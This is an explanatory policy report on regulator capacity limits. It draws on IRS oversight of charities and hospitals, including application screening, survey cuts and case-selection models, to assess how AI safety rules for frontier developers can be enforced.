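# Regulator capacity limits and the enforcement of AI safety rules

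## What enforcement capacity means, and why charity oversight is the test case

Enforcement capacity is the staff, expertise, access to information, legal powers and money that a regulator can use to oversee organizations. It matters for artificial intelligence because several governments now have safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and most of the work those rules require happens inside the company. For example, a developer must test a new model for dangerous abilities and address any it finds. Outsiders see mainly what the developer chooses to publish. If the regulator cannot tell a developer that skipped the testing from one that did it well, only developers that would have tested anyway will follow the rule.

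The rules so far are fairly light. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and finds the same four duties in each. The developer writes a safety framework describing the severe risks it foresees and how it will handle them, publishes the framework (often with parts blacked out), assesses the risks of its models, and takes measures to reduce them. Many of the nine also require reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is typical in requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Legislators have been warier of outside checks. Illinois kept a requirement for third-party evaluation, but California and New York dropped it from their bills before the governors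 signed them, and developers there need only disclose whether they used any such evaluation.

Of the five parts of capacity, legal powers are the easiest to see because anyone can read them in the statute, but they are a poor guide to the other four. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws against misinformation, argues that formal powers do not by themselves show that an agency can enforce those laws, and that staffing, funding, caseloads and published outcomes may show more. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI laws, also scores an oversight body's legal authority separately from its funding, staff and expertise. Capacity also depends on access to information. An agency with plenty of engineers and the power to fine still cannot enforce the rules effectively if it can read only what the company sends it.

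A regulator needs all five at once, and few have them all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions that have a body for evaluating AI models. Of those bodies, only the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, has no enforcement powers. But the AI Office is short of staff, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the shortage is worst in expertise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

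### The enforcement chain

Enforcement has five steps. In screening, staff or software go through the applications, returns and reports that everyone must file. In triage, the agency selects a few cases for a closer look, and the rest get no staff time. In the examination, officials read the books, question people or, with an AI developer, perhaps test the model. If they find a breach, they judge fault by working out whether the organization made an honest mistake, was careless or lied. The last step is imposing a penalty.

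Each step handles only the cases passed on by the one before, so a large maximum fine is weak evidence that much enforcement will follow. A case that nobody selects can't lead to a fine. The parts of capacity also affect different steps. Money and staff limit how many examinations an agency can do, while expertise and access limit what an examiner can find out in each one. An agency could therefore double its staff and still be unable to tell whether a developer was careless or lying.

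### The IRS as charity regulator

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has decades of experience with limited enforcement in its oversight of exempt organizations. These are charities and other bodies, from book clubs to hospital systems, that pay no federal income tax on condition that they serve an approved purpose. An IRS office called the Exempt Organizations function oversees them. The latest figures on its work come from *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division*, which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) issued in August 2026.

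In fiscal 2025 the function had 868 employees and a budget of $117.5 million to oversee about 1.9 million entities, which is about 2,200 entities per employee and about $62 per entity. Not all of that money goes to checking on entities, because the same office also rules on applications for exempt status, and it processed 144,953 requests that year.

The headcount also overstates current staffing. The parent division had 2,171 employees on paper, but 723 of them, roughly a third, took resignation offers or other incentives to leave. The 2025 figures include them because they were still in the personnel system during that fiscal year. If the Exempt Organizations function lost the same share, it fell to about 590 people, or one for every 3,200 entities.

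Extra money had been slow to produce extra enforcement even before the departures. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the function's budget rose by 63 percent and its staff by 58 percent, while the number of examinations it completed (reviews of an organization's books and records) fell by 15 percent. Managers told TIGTA that competing priorities and training had taken up staff time, and completions did rise in 2025 as the new hires started work. Part of the problem was therefore a delay between funding and results, which would hurt any regulator that hopes to staff up after a scare. Over a longer period, the hiring looks more like a recovery. *Keep Charitable Oversight in the IRS* (Hackney 2024) reports that the exempt-organization workforce fell from 889 in 2010 to around 550 in 2019, and that the share of organizations the IRS examined in a year fell from 0.38 percent to 0.13 percent.

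The averages overstate the problem, because most exempt organizations are tiny. GAO's *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2014), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, found that fewer than 3 percent of charities held more than 80 percent of the sector's assets. Hackney gives 1.48 million charities for 2022, and 3 percent of that is about 44,000. If the agency oversaw only those, each of its 868 employees would have about 50 organizations instead of 2,200, which is still a lot for one person when they include hospitals and universities.

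The effect of thin staffing on enforcement shows in how organizations lose their tax-exempt status. An organization that fails to file its yearly return or notice for three years in a row loses its status automatically, without an examiner, and 56,932 did in fiscal 2025. Only 44 lost it because of an examination. The comparison is rough, since failing to file is probably far more common than serious abuse and some of the non-filers may have shut down. Even so, the IRS revoked exempt status about 1,300 times as often under the one rule a computer can check as under all the rules that take a person to check, and those rules cover nearly everything that matters about a charity's conduct.

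### What charities and AI developers have in common

The IRS depends heavily on what charities report about themselves. Most larger exempt organizations file Form 990, a yearly information return, and examiners and the public both start from it. The law requires the IRS to review every charitable hospital's benefit to its community at least once every three years, but TIGTA explains that IRS agents do this without contacting the hospital. They fill in a survey using the hospital's Form 990 and public sources such as Medicare data and hospital websites. AI regulators depend in much the same way on companies to report incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives the example of the RubyGems incident of May 2026, which OpenAI did not report, perhaps in part because the scope of the legal duty is uncertain.

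Charity law has the same problem with its central word. Hackney quotes another scholar's complaint that "charity" in American law is "exasperatingly variable and confusing", and TIGTA warned in 2025 that the vague definition of community benefit made it hard for both hospitals and the IRS to tell whether a hospital was doing enough to earn its exemption. In *Managing Discretion*, a paper on how inspectors exercise judgment, Black (2001) points out that loosely worded rules make it easier to persuade and negotiate, while precise rules make it easier to punish. To penalize someone under a loose standard, an agency first has to win an argument about what the standard means. AI safety frameworks add a further complication because developers write much of the standard themselves.

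Neither regulator gets much help from victims. A business has owners with a reason to sue when managers misuse its money, as Hackney notes, but a charity has no shareholders, and its donors may never learn that their gifts were misused. An AI developer's customers get no worse service when it skips testing whether its model would help with biological weapons. The people put at risk are strangers, who have nothing to complain about until something goes wrong.

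The IRS exists to collect revenue, and some critics want charity oversight moved elsewhere because they see it as a distraction from that job. Exempt organizations do pay some tax, mostly on business income unrelated to their purpose, and the IRS assessed $979.9 million in fiscal 2025. But most of those returns are filed without any prompting from the division, so an additional examiner does not obviously pay for himself. Hackney rejects the critics' conclusion. He argues that charities make good tax shelters, so someone who understands tax has to watch them. But he agrees that Congress has long been unwilling to pay for that oversight. A regulator of AI safety has an even weaker case to make to a budget committee, since the most it can achieve is to prevent an accident.

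It is hard to say how much misconduct goes undetected. GAO found in 2014 that the Exempt Organizations function had no measure of compliance across the charitable sector, and so could not tell whether its work was improving compliance. The IRS set up a planning unit in 2017 and gave it such measures, and GAO now counts its recommendation as carried out. Hackney, who thinks Congress has badly underfunded the function, concedes that the IRS has rarely found significant noncompliance among charities and that it is hard to prove the staff shortage has caused failures. A low count of violations would result if the sector were honest, but also if the agency examined only one organization in 800. The charity record is thus much better evidence of how an agency behaves when it is short of staff than of how much harm results. It applies least well to AI in the number of organizations overseen, since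 an AI regulator would watch a few dozen firms instead of millions of charities.

### Why organizations break rules

When an examiner finds a breach, the right response depends on why it happened. Robert Kagan and John Scholz published the best-known account of the reasons in 1984. As Black summarizes it, they sorted firms into three types. Amoral calculators care only about profit and break a rule when the gain is bigger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Political citizens are ordinarily willing to obey but will refuse a rule they consider arbitrary or unreasonable. The organizationally incompetent mean to comply but fail because their internal controls are weak or they do not know the law.

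Kagan and Scholz matched a response to each type. The inspector acts as a policeman to deter calculators, negotiates with political citizens and is ready to explain or bend a rule, and teaches the incompetent. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, reviews the evidence and finds that advice and persuasion can be disastrous with firms that have no intention of complying, and that letting such firms off discourages the good ones. Deterrence works better on rational actors than on incompetent ones. Gunningham thinks that starting gently and escalating against firms that do not respond suits only regulators who meet the same firms often. The IRS has one employee for every 2,200 entities, so it rarely deals with the same one twice.

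Purely calculating firms may be less common than deterrence theory implies. Scholz (1997) reports that safety improves in American workplaces after inspectors impose a penalty, but that the size of the penalty makes little difference, which is odd if managers are weighing the costs of a violation. Most firms in the research Black reviews are classified as political citizens or as incompetent. That finding calls for caution, because much of the research relies on inspectors' impressions. One group of researchers in Black's review noticed that officers who preferred cooperation tended to blame violations on causes that cooperation could fix. Inspectors will also classify a firm that successfully deceives them as a political citizen.

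The types also describe breaches better than they describe firms. Black reports Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's objection that a company can be a calculator in one division and a good citizen in another, or change from one to the other within a month. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe long-run studies in which some companies' offending changes over time, while a small number of offenders account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. A company's record therefore helps regulators decide where to look, but it does not establish what happened in a particular case.

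The distinctions that matter most for AI are slightly different. An incompetent developer means to comply but lacks the skill or organization. A negligent developer could comply but does not take reasonable care. A deceptive developer knowingly misleads the regulator or the public. Suppose three companies publish very similar reports, each wrongly stating that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. The first company's evaluators designed a bad test without realizing it. The second company's staff knew how to run a proper test, but managers cut it short to meet a launch date. The third company ran a proper test, disliked the result and reported a different one.

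Only the incompetent developer has a close match in Kagan and Scholz's scheme. Deception overlaps with amoral calculation, but an amoral calculator can also break a rule openly and pay the fine, and a political citizen who thinks a test is pointless may fake the paperwork and feel justified. Negligence has no matching type because it is a legal judgment about how much care was reasonable, and the motive could be thrift, haste or inattention. The three kinds of developer also leave out one type in the scheme, the company that refuses a requirement on principle. That company may be a serious enforcement problem, but the regulator knows about it because the company openly states its refusal.

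## How checks get shorter when staff are short

An agency that is short of staff can check fewer organizations or spend less time on each one. It often has little control over the number, because applicants for exempt status are waiting for an answer and a statute sets the schedule for reviewing hospitals. That leaves shortening each check, which is also easier because few outsiders will notice. Official statistics count completed reviews but rarely record what the reviewer looked at.

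### The three-page application

Until July 2014, groups seeking IRS recognition as charities filled in the 26-page Form 1023. In 2011 the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that looks after taxpayers' interests, proposed a simpler form for small groups. The IRS refused because it thought the long form taught applicants the rules, and an advisory committee took the same view in 2012. Then the backlog of applications grew while the agency's resources shrank. Its budget fell 17 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2017 (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2019). In 2014 the IRS changed its mind and introduced the three-page Form 1023-EZ.

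TIGTA's *More Information Is Needed to Make Informed Decisions on Streamlined Applications* (2022) describes how little applicants now have to provide. Groups with assets of up to $250,000 and expected yearly receipts of up to $50,000 can use the short form, though churches, schools and hospitals cannot. Applicants mostly tick boxes to attest that they meet the legal requirements. They do not send the articles of incorporation, budget or full account of their plans that the IRS expects with the long form. Since 2018 they have also had to describe their mission or main activities in no more than 250 characters. By fiscal 2021, three-quarters of the charity applications that the IRS closed were on the short form.

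The IRS shortened its review as well as the form. A tax examiner compares the applicant's name, address and identification number with IRS records, checks for a match on a list of terrorists, makes sure the form is complete and the fee is paid, and reads the 250 characters. The examiner does not contact the applicant or search the internet. If nothing looks wrong, the IRS grants the group charity status. In fiscal 2020 this took 27 days on average, compared with 104 days for short-form applications that a more senior agent looked into.

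A charity has to pass two legal tests, an operational test of what it does and an organizational test of what its founding documents say. The documents must limit it to charitable purposes and ensure that its assets go to such a purpose if it closes. An examiner who never sees the documents can't apply the organizational test, so the Taxpayer Advocate Service applied it afterwards to corporations that the IRS had approved on the short form. *A Problem of the IRS's Own Making* describes how the Service's researchers took representative samples of these corporations in 20 states where articles of incorporation are free to read online, then checked the articles for the two required clauses.

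Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of the Extent to Which the IRS Continues to Erroneously Approve* puts the failure rate at 37 percent in 2015, 26 percent in 2016, 42 percent in 2017 and 46 percent in 2019. ThinkAdvisor's *Oops IRS Wrongly Gave Tax Exempt Status to Many EZ Filers* (2016) gives a sample of 408 organizations for the 2015 study, and Wagenmaker Law, a law firm, gives 337 for 2017. In the 2019 study, 159 of 347 organizations failed. The IRS had added the mission statement by then, but it evidently did not help. One approved group had articles with no statement of purpose and a clause leaving its assets to a named individual.

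The IRS rejected these studies, calling them "statistically unrepresentative", according to *IRS Data Book for 2019 Published* (2020), a note in a newsletter on nonprofit law. The samples covered fewer than half the states, but it is hard to see why a state that puts its records online would have much worse charities. The IRS's better objection was that good documents do not show how a group will behave. Bad articles are often a drafting mistake that the group can fix with an amendment, and the IRS generally does not revoke exempt status over them. The 46 percent is therefore mostly a count of faulty paperwork, and is very weak evidence of how many approved groups were shams.

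The IRS's own procedure provides better evidence, because it picks 3 percent of short-form applications at random for a fuller review. In that review, an agent looks at the group's website and asks for its documents and for information about its activities and finances. TIGTA found that about three in ten of these applicants failed to get approval between fiscal 2018 and 2021, compared with one in ten under the standard review. Random selection makes the two groups of applicants alike, so the standard review would have approved the extra two in ten. Some of them may have qualified and never answered the agent's letter. However, the Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that almost 20 percent of applicants in an earlier batch of fuller reviews did not legally qualify.

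Going back to the long form might not have lowered the approval rate. The IRS approved 95 percent of long-form applications in those four years and 87 percent of short ones, mainly because it sent back more of the short ones as incomplete. It denied under 1 percent of either. A research firm hired by the IRS found no evidence that making everyone use the long form would lead to more denials. The reason seems to be that reviewers of the long form held up approval until applicants corrected bad articles, rather than turning them away. The IRS says this added weeks. Among approved groups that examiners later reviewed, 16 percent of those that had used the short form had problems with their documents, compared with 6 percent of those that had used the long one.

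The long review thus largely helped incompetent applicants, whose mistakes were fixed before they were approved. The denial rate was tiny before the IRS shortened the check and stayed tiny afterwards, so this kind of benefit is easy to lose without anyone noticing. Requiring applicants to submit their organizing documents would restore part of it and would not take much work. Most applicants already have these documents, because all 50 states generally collect them from nonprofit corporations. The IRS was worried partly about its own time, since staff would have to download each attachment from one system and upload it to another. In 2022 it agreed to assess whether it could require the documents.

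### Applicants who lie

To test whether the short form would catch dishonest applicants, TIGTA invented five organizations and applied on their behalf. Four claimed a proper charitable purpose, and the IRS approved all four and put them on the public list that donors use to check whether a gift is deductible. The fifth stated a mission that the law does not allow, and the examiner correctly passed it to a specialist. As far as TIGTA could tell, staff followed their procedures in all five cases, but those procedures caught only the organization whose own application showed it was ineligible.

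IRS managers replied that people can lie on the long form too. TIGTA agreed, but argued that having to invent documents and detailed plans would deter some people. Both points seem right. The charity at the center of the American college admissions scandal had operated since 2012, before the short form existed, and according to Nonprofit Quarterly it raised no red flags at the IRS. The FBI found it through a tip in an unrelated securities case.

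A New York case shows how much easier the short form made it to get approval. In *76 Fake Charities Shared a Mailbox. The I.R.S. Approved Them All*, Fahrenthold, Closson and Tate (2022) reported that a man convicted of stock-market fraud had obtained approval for 76 nonprofits. Many borrowed the names of famous charities. The "American Cancer Society of Michigan" gave its address as a rented mailbox on Staten Island, and the real American Cancer Society had already warned the IRS about the man behind it. Prosecutors accused him of taking about $152,000 in donations through 23 of the groups, and he pleaded not guilty.

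According to The New York Times, the IRS approved 17 of his groups between 2014 and 2018 under the longer review, then 56 more in the two years after he switched to the short form in 2019. The longer review had not stopped him, but it had been slow and tedious enough to limit how many charities he could create. Detecting the scheme required very little expertise. Software could have counted how many new charities used the same address, but no step in the standard review did this.

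The IRS said it would make up for lighter screening with later examinations, but TIGTA counted 1,328 examinations against 216,709 short-form approvals for fiscal 2018 to 2021, or 0.6 percent. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* records 145,202 closed applications for exempt status of all kinds in fiscal 2025. The IRS approved 88.6 percent of them and denied 149. It denied 117 of the 137,543 applicants for charity status, about one in 1,200. Nearly all the other unsuccessful applicants withdrew or failed to supply something the IRS needed.

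### Hospitals: from 207 questions to 17

The IRS could not cut the number of hospital reviews very far, because the Affordable Care Act sets a three-year cycle for them, but it could decide what each review involved. The survey that agents filled in about each hospital had 207 questions until fiscal 2022 and has had 17 since fiscal 2023.

The official reason, according to TIGTA's *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025), is that many of the survey's questions went beyond the review of community benefit that the statute requires. Managers reached that conclusion in April 2022 after going through the survey with subject experts and IRS lawyers. For example, they dropped questions about unrelated business income and about whether the hospital had assessed its community's health needs. The same statute requires hospitals to do that assessment but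 does not require the IRS to cover it in this review.

The average review fell from 7.5 hours in fiscal 2021 to 3.8 hours in 2024. With about 900 reviews a year, that saves some 3,300 hours, roughly what two employees work in a year. The agents used the time for other cases. What happened to the results can be seen in TIGTA's figures:

| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
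| Hospital surveys closed | 1,115 | 1,219 | 877 | 887 | 916 |
| Hospitals referred for examination | 73 | 64 | 0 | redacted | redacted |
| Examinations closed | 22 | 56 | 16 | 7 | redacted |
| Examinations ending in no change | 41% | 48% | 81% | 86% | redacted |

Referrals fell 98 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to TIGTA. The decline in surveys explains little of this. At the 2022 referral rate, the 877 surveys in 2023 would have produced about 46 referrals.

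The shorter survey seems a much more likely cause of the drop in referrals than the IRS's explanation, as reported by TIGTA, that hospitals have become more familiar with the requirements and comply better. Referrals went from 64 to zero in the year the questions disappeared, whereas better compliance would normally show up as a gradual decline. TIGTA also dates the decline to the shorter survey. There is some evidence for the IRS's explanation. The 16 examinations that closed in 2023 must have come from earlier referrals, since there were no new ones that year, and four-fifths of those examinations found nothing to change. Referrals from the longer survey may therefore have included fewer hospitals with real problems by the end, though 16 cases is a very small number.

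Agents still found some faults. If the only problem is with a hospital's policy on financial help for poor patients, the agent refers the hospital for a compliance check, a lighter review than an examination. The IRS completed 64 such checks on hospitals in fiscal 2023 and 75 in 2024, and about four in five ended with the hospital agreeing to correct something. A typical correction was adding missing eligibility criteria to the policy.

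That example shows how shallow the question is. An agent checks whether the hospital has a financial assistance policy, whether the public can get it, and whether it states who is eligible and how the hospital calculates the help it gives. The law sets no minimum level of help, so a hospital could pass with a very stingy policy. It could also pass with a generous policy that it ignores. TIGTA cites a 2019 investigation by KFF Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, which found that 45 percent of nonprofit hospitals routinely billed patients who were poor enough to qualify for help. The journalists estimated that these hospitals billed $2.7 billion to patients who would probably have qualified under the hospitals' own rules if they had applied.

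A longer survey would not fix this, because the standard itself is vague. It comes from a 1969 IRS ruling that lists six factors in a hospital's favor, such as an emergency room open to everyone, without specifying how much of each is enough or how to weigh them. Several of the factors no longer distinguish charitable hospitals from commercial ones, which also run open emergency rooms and take Medicare patients. The hospital associations that TIGTA interviewed like the flexibility. A reasonable argument for it is that a fixed spending target would push hospitals toward whatever meets the target and away from what their towns need. IRS managers said that changing the law was up to the Treasury and Congress.

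The agency also lost track of some of the hospitals. TIGTA found that the IRS's list for the 2022 to 2024 review cycle included 2,645 hospitals but was missing 142 that belonged on it. Managers had left out 73 because they relied on a code in the hospitals' accounts instead of checking which hospitals had filed the hospital schedule of Form 990. Another 56 were new hospitals that the yearly update would have added, but the IRS skipped the update for two years while it tried and failed to automate the process. Errors in moving data between systems accounted for 11, and the IRS had misclassified the remaining two as private foundations. It has since changed how it builds the list.

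To make up for the shorter survey, the IRS began using data to pick out hospitals at risk of breaking the wider rules. It chose 45 organizations to examine. By November 2024, examiners had started on 36 and finished none.

### The lightest checks and the newest staff

The IRS division that oversees charities, pension plans and government bodies cut compliance checks far more than it cut examinations, even though the checks take little work. In a compliance check, an employee looks at whether an organization keeps proper records and reports the right things, without comparing its return with its books. The division closed 13,349 of these checks in fiscal 2021 and 4,622 in 2025, a fall of 65 percent.

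Managers attribute the drop to training and shifting workloads. Most of it came between 2021 and 2022, before the division had any new recruits to train, so the shifting workloads probably mattered more. In 2025 the division started fewer checks so that it could move staff to higher-priority work, including applications for exempt status and registrations for clean energy tax credits. TIGTA reports that the unfinished checks will go to "the remaining four employees". Applicants who wait too long will phone the IRS or a member of Congress, but organizations don't complain about not being checked. The decline in checks is unfortunate because the hospital figures suggest that a light check works well on organizations that mean to comply.

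More money should eventually relieve this kind of pressure, but it works slowly. The Exempt Organizations function completed fewer examinations in fiscal 2025 than in 2021 despite its much larger budget, and the timing of the money helps explain why. Most of it came from the Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed in August 2022. The function kept shrinking for another year, from 541 employees in 2022 to 496 in 2023, before growing to 646 in 2024 and 868 in 2025. At least 43 percent of its staff in 2025 had therefore been there for two years or less.

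New examiners reduce an office's output before they add to it. Suppose an office of 500 hires 200 people who complete no examinations in their first year, and each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The office loses the work of 40 experienced people, so its output falls by 8 percent even though its staff has grown by 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but TIGTA's report contains signs of the same effect. Managers in the pension function moved employees from a program for correcting mistakes to examinations and new-hire training. The functions that oversee municipal bonds and local governments gave recruits simple cases with few issues, and a larger share of examinations there ended with no change. A growing agency may therefore do fewer examinations for a year or two, and find less in the ones it does.

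The recruits had barely started to produce when the resignation offers began in January 2025. The IRS got little back for the money it spent on training if most of those who left were recruits, and lost the people who knew how to do the hard cases if most were veterans. Congress had meanwhile taken back about two-thirds of the $79.4 billion it gave the IRS. Going by this episode, turning an appropriation into finished examinations takes about three years, and undoing that work takes much less time.

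### AI rules that a company meets by filing a document

An official can quickly check that a developer has published the safety framework SB 53 requires. The official finds the document on the company's website and makes sure it covers the topics in the statute, much as an IRS agent confirms that a hospital has a financial assistance policy and that it includes eligibility criteria. But the official can't learn from the framework whether the company ran the tests it describes and delayed a launch when the results were bad, because those events happen inside the company. A regulator under pressure to show activity could still truthfully report that it had reviewed every framework in the state.

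AI regulators have so few companies to watch that they at least have time to read slowly, and the hospital reviews suggest that this helps. Agents working through 207 questions never contacted a hospital either, but they still referred 73 for examination in a year. An official with a week for one developer could compare its framework with the test results it published for each model and look for promised tests that are missing. That would expose many incompetent developers and some negligent ones. A deceptive developer would make sure its documents were consistent, and would probably pass for the same reason that TIGTA's four invented charities did.

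## How an agency chooses whom to examine

Examining an organization takes far longer than looking at a form, so an agency can examine only a tiny fraction of the organizations it oversees. Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million information returns in fiscal 2025, according to TIGTA. The IRS counts 889 examinations that year from the main Form 990 series, or about one for every 1,700 returns filed. At that ratio, even very skilled examiners achieve little if the agency selects the wrong returns.

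### From tax return to case file

A 2020 GAO review gives the fullest account of how the IRS chooses whom to examine. It centers on a scoring system that the IRS introduced in 2016, with separate versions for the full Form 990, the shorter Form 990-EZ and Form 990-PF, which private foundations file.

A computer first ran each return through a set of queries, which are simple tests of the answers on the form, such as whether a figure exceeds a dollar threshold. The three versions used 354 queries in total, and examiners wrote many of them without help from statisticians. Each query that flagged a problem added points to the return's score. A definite breach serious enough that the organization could lose its exemption added ten points. A suspicious answer that might have an innocent explanation added five, a missing form or schedule added two, and an inconsistency between parts of the return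 added one. A return with one definite breach, two suspicious answers and a missing schedule would therefore score 22.

About twice a year, the IRS scored some 300,000 Form 990s this way and ranked the 20,000 or so that passed a minimum score. A classifier, an employee who decides which returns deserve a closer look, worked down the list from the top. The classifier skipped organizations the IRS had examined recently and returns that were getting too old, because the agency generally has three years from filing to finish an examination.

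Each year planners write a work plan that sets how many examinations of each type the division should start and finish, and a board of executives approves it. The planners then tell classifiers how many returns they need at each level of difficulty, based partly on which examiners are free. The chosen returns wait on a "virtual shelf" until an examiner of the right grade can take them. The makeup of the staff therefore affects who gets examined, because new examiners need easy cases.

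Managers and examiners can still turn a case down after it has been selected. In fiscal 2019 the IRS did not examine about 20 percent of the exempt-organization returns it had selected. It dropped almost 30 percent of those because the deadline was too close, and officials could not explain why the returns had gone to the field so late.

### Complaints, projects and new applicants

The IRS also finds cases in other ways. GAO's figures for closed examinations, which count payroll tax and other related returns as well as Form 990s, break down as follows:

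| Source of the case | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990 scoring model | 1,430 (29%) | 1,497 (40%) |
| Scoring models for Forms 990-EZ and 990-PF | 350 (7%) | 347 (9%) |
| Complaints | 960 (20%) | 562 (15%) |
| Follow-up of newly approved applicants | 669 (14%) | 565 (15%) |
| Refund claims and similar requests | 456 (9%) | 353 (9%) |
| Projects with the IRS research division | 214 (4%) | 78 (2%) |
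| Themed projects | 4 (under 1%) | 21 (1%) |
| Other, including training cases and older queries | 826 (17%) | 303 (8%) |
| Total | 4,909 | 3,726 |

Complaints, which the IRS calls referrals, come from the public and from other parts of the agency. Classifiers throw out those that have nothing to do with tax or offer no evidence. They rank the rest by how likely each is to end in revocation or a large tax bill, using the organization's website, outside databases and its tax history. Complaints with strong signs of fraud or terrorism go to an examiner immediately. The IRS planned in fiscal 2025 to use AI to help sort complaints. In April 2026, it publicly called for tips about misuse of federal money, including by tax-exempt groups (IRS, 2026).

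The follow-up examinations cover groups that received charity status through the three-page application, and the IRS picks them by sampling and queries. Themed projects start with a staff member's idea. If the board approves it, the IRS looks for organizations that fit, such as private foundations that make loans or businesses that have converted into charities. This is probably the most thoughtful way to choose, because someone has to say in advance what the problem is and why it matters. Themed projects were new in those two years and produced only 25 closed examinations in total.

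The total number of examinations fell by 24 percent between 2018 and 2019, partly because a government shutdown closed the agency for 21 working days. But examinations that began with a complaint fell by 41 percent, while those from the Form 990 model rose slightly. As its capacity shrank, the IRS relied less on complaints and more on the model's scores.

### What the scores were worth

GAO judged the Form 990 model mainly by its change rate, the share of closed examinations that led to any correction of a return. Between fiscal 2016 and 2019, 87 percent of the examinations credited to the model ended in a change, compared with 82 percent for other sources. However, before 2016 the IRS had used about 150 queries without any scoring, and examinations from those queries also had a change rate of 87 percent, so the scoring had made no difference to the rate. In 2019 the three models together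 had a change rate of 85 percent, compared with 88 percent for all the other sources.

GAO also compared each return's score with the result of its examination. If the points measured risk, returns with higher scores should have led to changes more often. The correlation between score and change rate was -0.02, which means there was almost no linear relationship between them. Returns scoring 45 or more did lead to changes slightly more often, but the IRS had examined only 65 of them in four years. An IRS contractor had found much the same pattern in 2018.

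This finding is a little less damning than it sounds, because GAO could match scores to only 45 percent of the examined returns, and the IRS had picked its cases from a list that left out more than nine returns in ten. The listed returns may well have been worse than the rest, even though their order on the list did not predict which were worst. To find out, the IRS would have needed to examine a random sample of unlisted returns and compare the results.

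Most of the changes credited to the model came from returns it had not picked. An examiner who opens a charity's Form 990 may also examine its returns for other years or its payroll tax returns. If the charity never filed a required return, the examiner can prepare a substitute and examine that. The IRS counts each of these as a separate examination. These extra returns made up 56 percent of the model's closed examinations and had a change rate of 94 percent, compared with 78 percent for the returns the model had scored. The extra returns so accounted for about three-fifths of the changes.

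The model may deserve some credit for those, because without it the examiner might never have visited the charity. A group with a messy Form 990 could also easily have messy payroll records, and some of the queries looked for missing payroll returns. GAO could not check how often the queries had led examiners to the right issue, because the IRS lacked server space and had overwritten the data with each new run of the model.

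Examinations credited to the model also led to less proposed tax, an average of $2,460 per return, compared with $19,042 for all other examinations of exempt organizations. This nearly eightfold gap is hard to reconcile with the division's claim that the model directed staff to the issues with the greatest impact, even though tax is a poor measure of a charity's misconduct. A charity that exists mainly to employ its founder's relatives might owe very little tax and still deserve to lose its exemption.

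An IRS official gave GAO the likely explanation: it is not difficult to find a small issue on a return, whatever its score. The change rate counts a late payroll form and a looted charity as one change each. Suppose one examiner checks ten organizations for missing forms and corrects nine of them, while another investigates ten suspected cases of insiders enriching themselves and proves three. The first has a change rate of 90 percent and the second 30 percent, though most people would prefer the second examiner's results. A manager who has to defend the figure each year will be tempted to order more cases of the first sort. (The numbers are invented, but the temptation is real enough.)

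The division did have a measure of severity, which scored each outcome from one (no change) to ten (revocation). But it had no documented reason for the weights, and it did not use the measure because officials doubted that staff had set them consistently.

The points going into the model were no more reliable. GAO estimated that staff had given 24 percent of the queries a value that did not clearly follow from the division's own definitions. They raised one query from five points to ten to make it more likely that someone would read certain attachments the software could not check. Many queries also overlapped. One payroll tax query flagged 910 returns, and another that shared some of its criteria flagged all of them too, so each return got ten points instead of five, which was enough to put it on the list.

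Like the review of short-form applications, the model would also tend to miss careful lies, and better arithmetic would not have fixed this. Its queries searched mostly for gaps, contradictions and odd figures, which a disorganized treasurer produces.

### What the IRS has changed

IRS officials told GAO in September 2023 that they had suspended the point scoring. In 2024 they described a replacement that tracks how each query performs. Once enough examinations have tested a query, staff review the results and decide whether to keep, change or remove it. The IRS also reviews its queries every year and saves the data from each run.

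These are improvements, but the replacement could repeat the old mistake. The division's measures for testing queries included the change rate and examination time, and a trivial error that an examiner can fix quickly does well on both. As of October 2024, the IRS had still not given GAO documented, measurable objectives for choosing returns, the first of GAO's 13 recommendations in 2020. Without such objectives, staff can tell which queries lead to changes but not whether those changes were worth the effort.

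Learning which queries work will also be slow. If the IRS still has about 350 queries, its 889 examinations in 2025 average between two and three per query. Returns usually match several queries, so each query is tested more often than that, but it might still take many years to fairly test a query for a rare and serious abuse.

The rest of the IRS has a similar problem with newer technology. The agency uses machine learning to help choose individual, corporate and partnership returns for examination. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) explains that the IRS trained these models on current returns without using the results of past examinations. Models trained this way learn what a normal return looks like and flag unusual ones. One model let the IRS move 14 employees from classifying returns to examining them, but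 the agency had no process for checking whether the models chose better cases than the older methods did. It agreed to set up such checks, subject to staffing. The IRS's fiscal 2025 plans for charities included "advanced modeling techniques" for choosing cases, and the accounting firm EY (2026) expects the division to use AI more for this purpose.

### When selection looks political

Choosing targets by their politics, or appearing to, is a more dangerous failure than using a weak scoring system, which wastes examiners' time. The best-known case at the IRS concerned applications for tax-exempt status. In May 2013 TIGTA reported that staff had selected applications for extra scrutiny if the group's name included terms such as "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12", which were common among conservative groups. Staff were supposed to look for applicants that might do too much political campaigning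 to qualify. The law was vague about how much was too much, and searching for names was a quick way to sort a large number of applications, but a group's name is weak evidence of what it does. Many of the applicants waited a year or more for a decision, and the IRS sent some of them unnecessary questions, including requests for donors' names.

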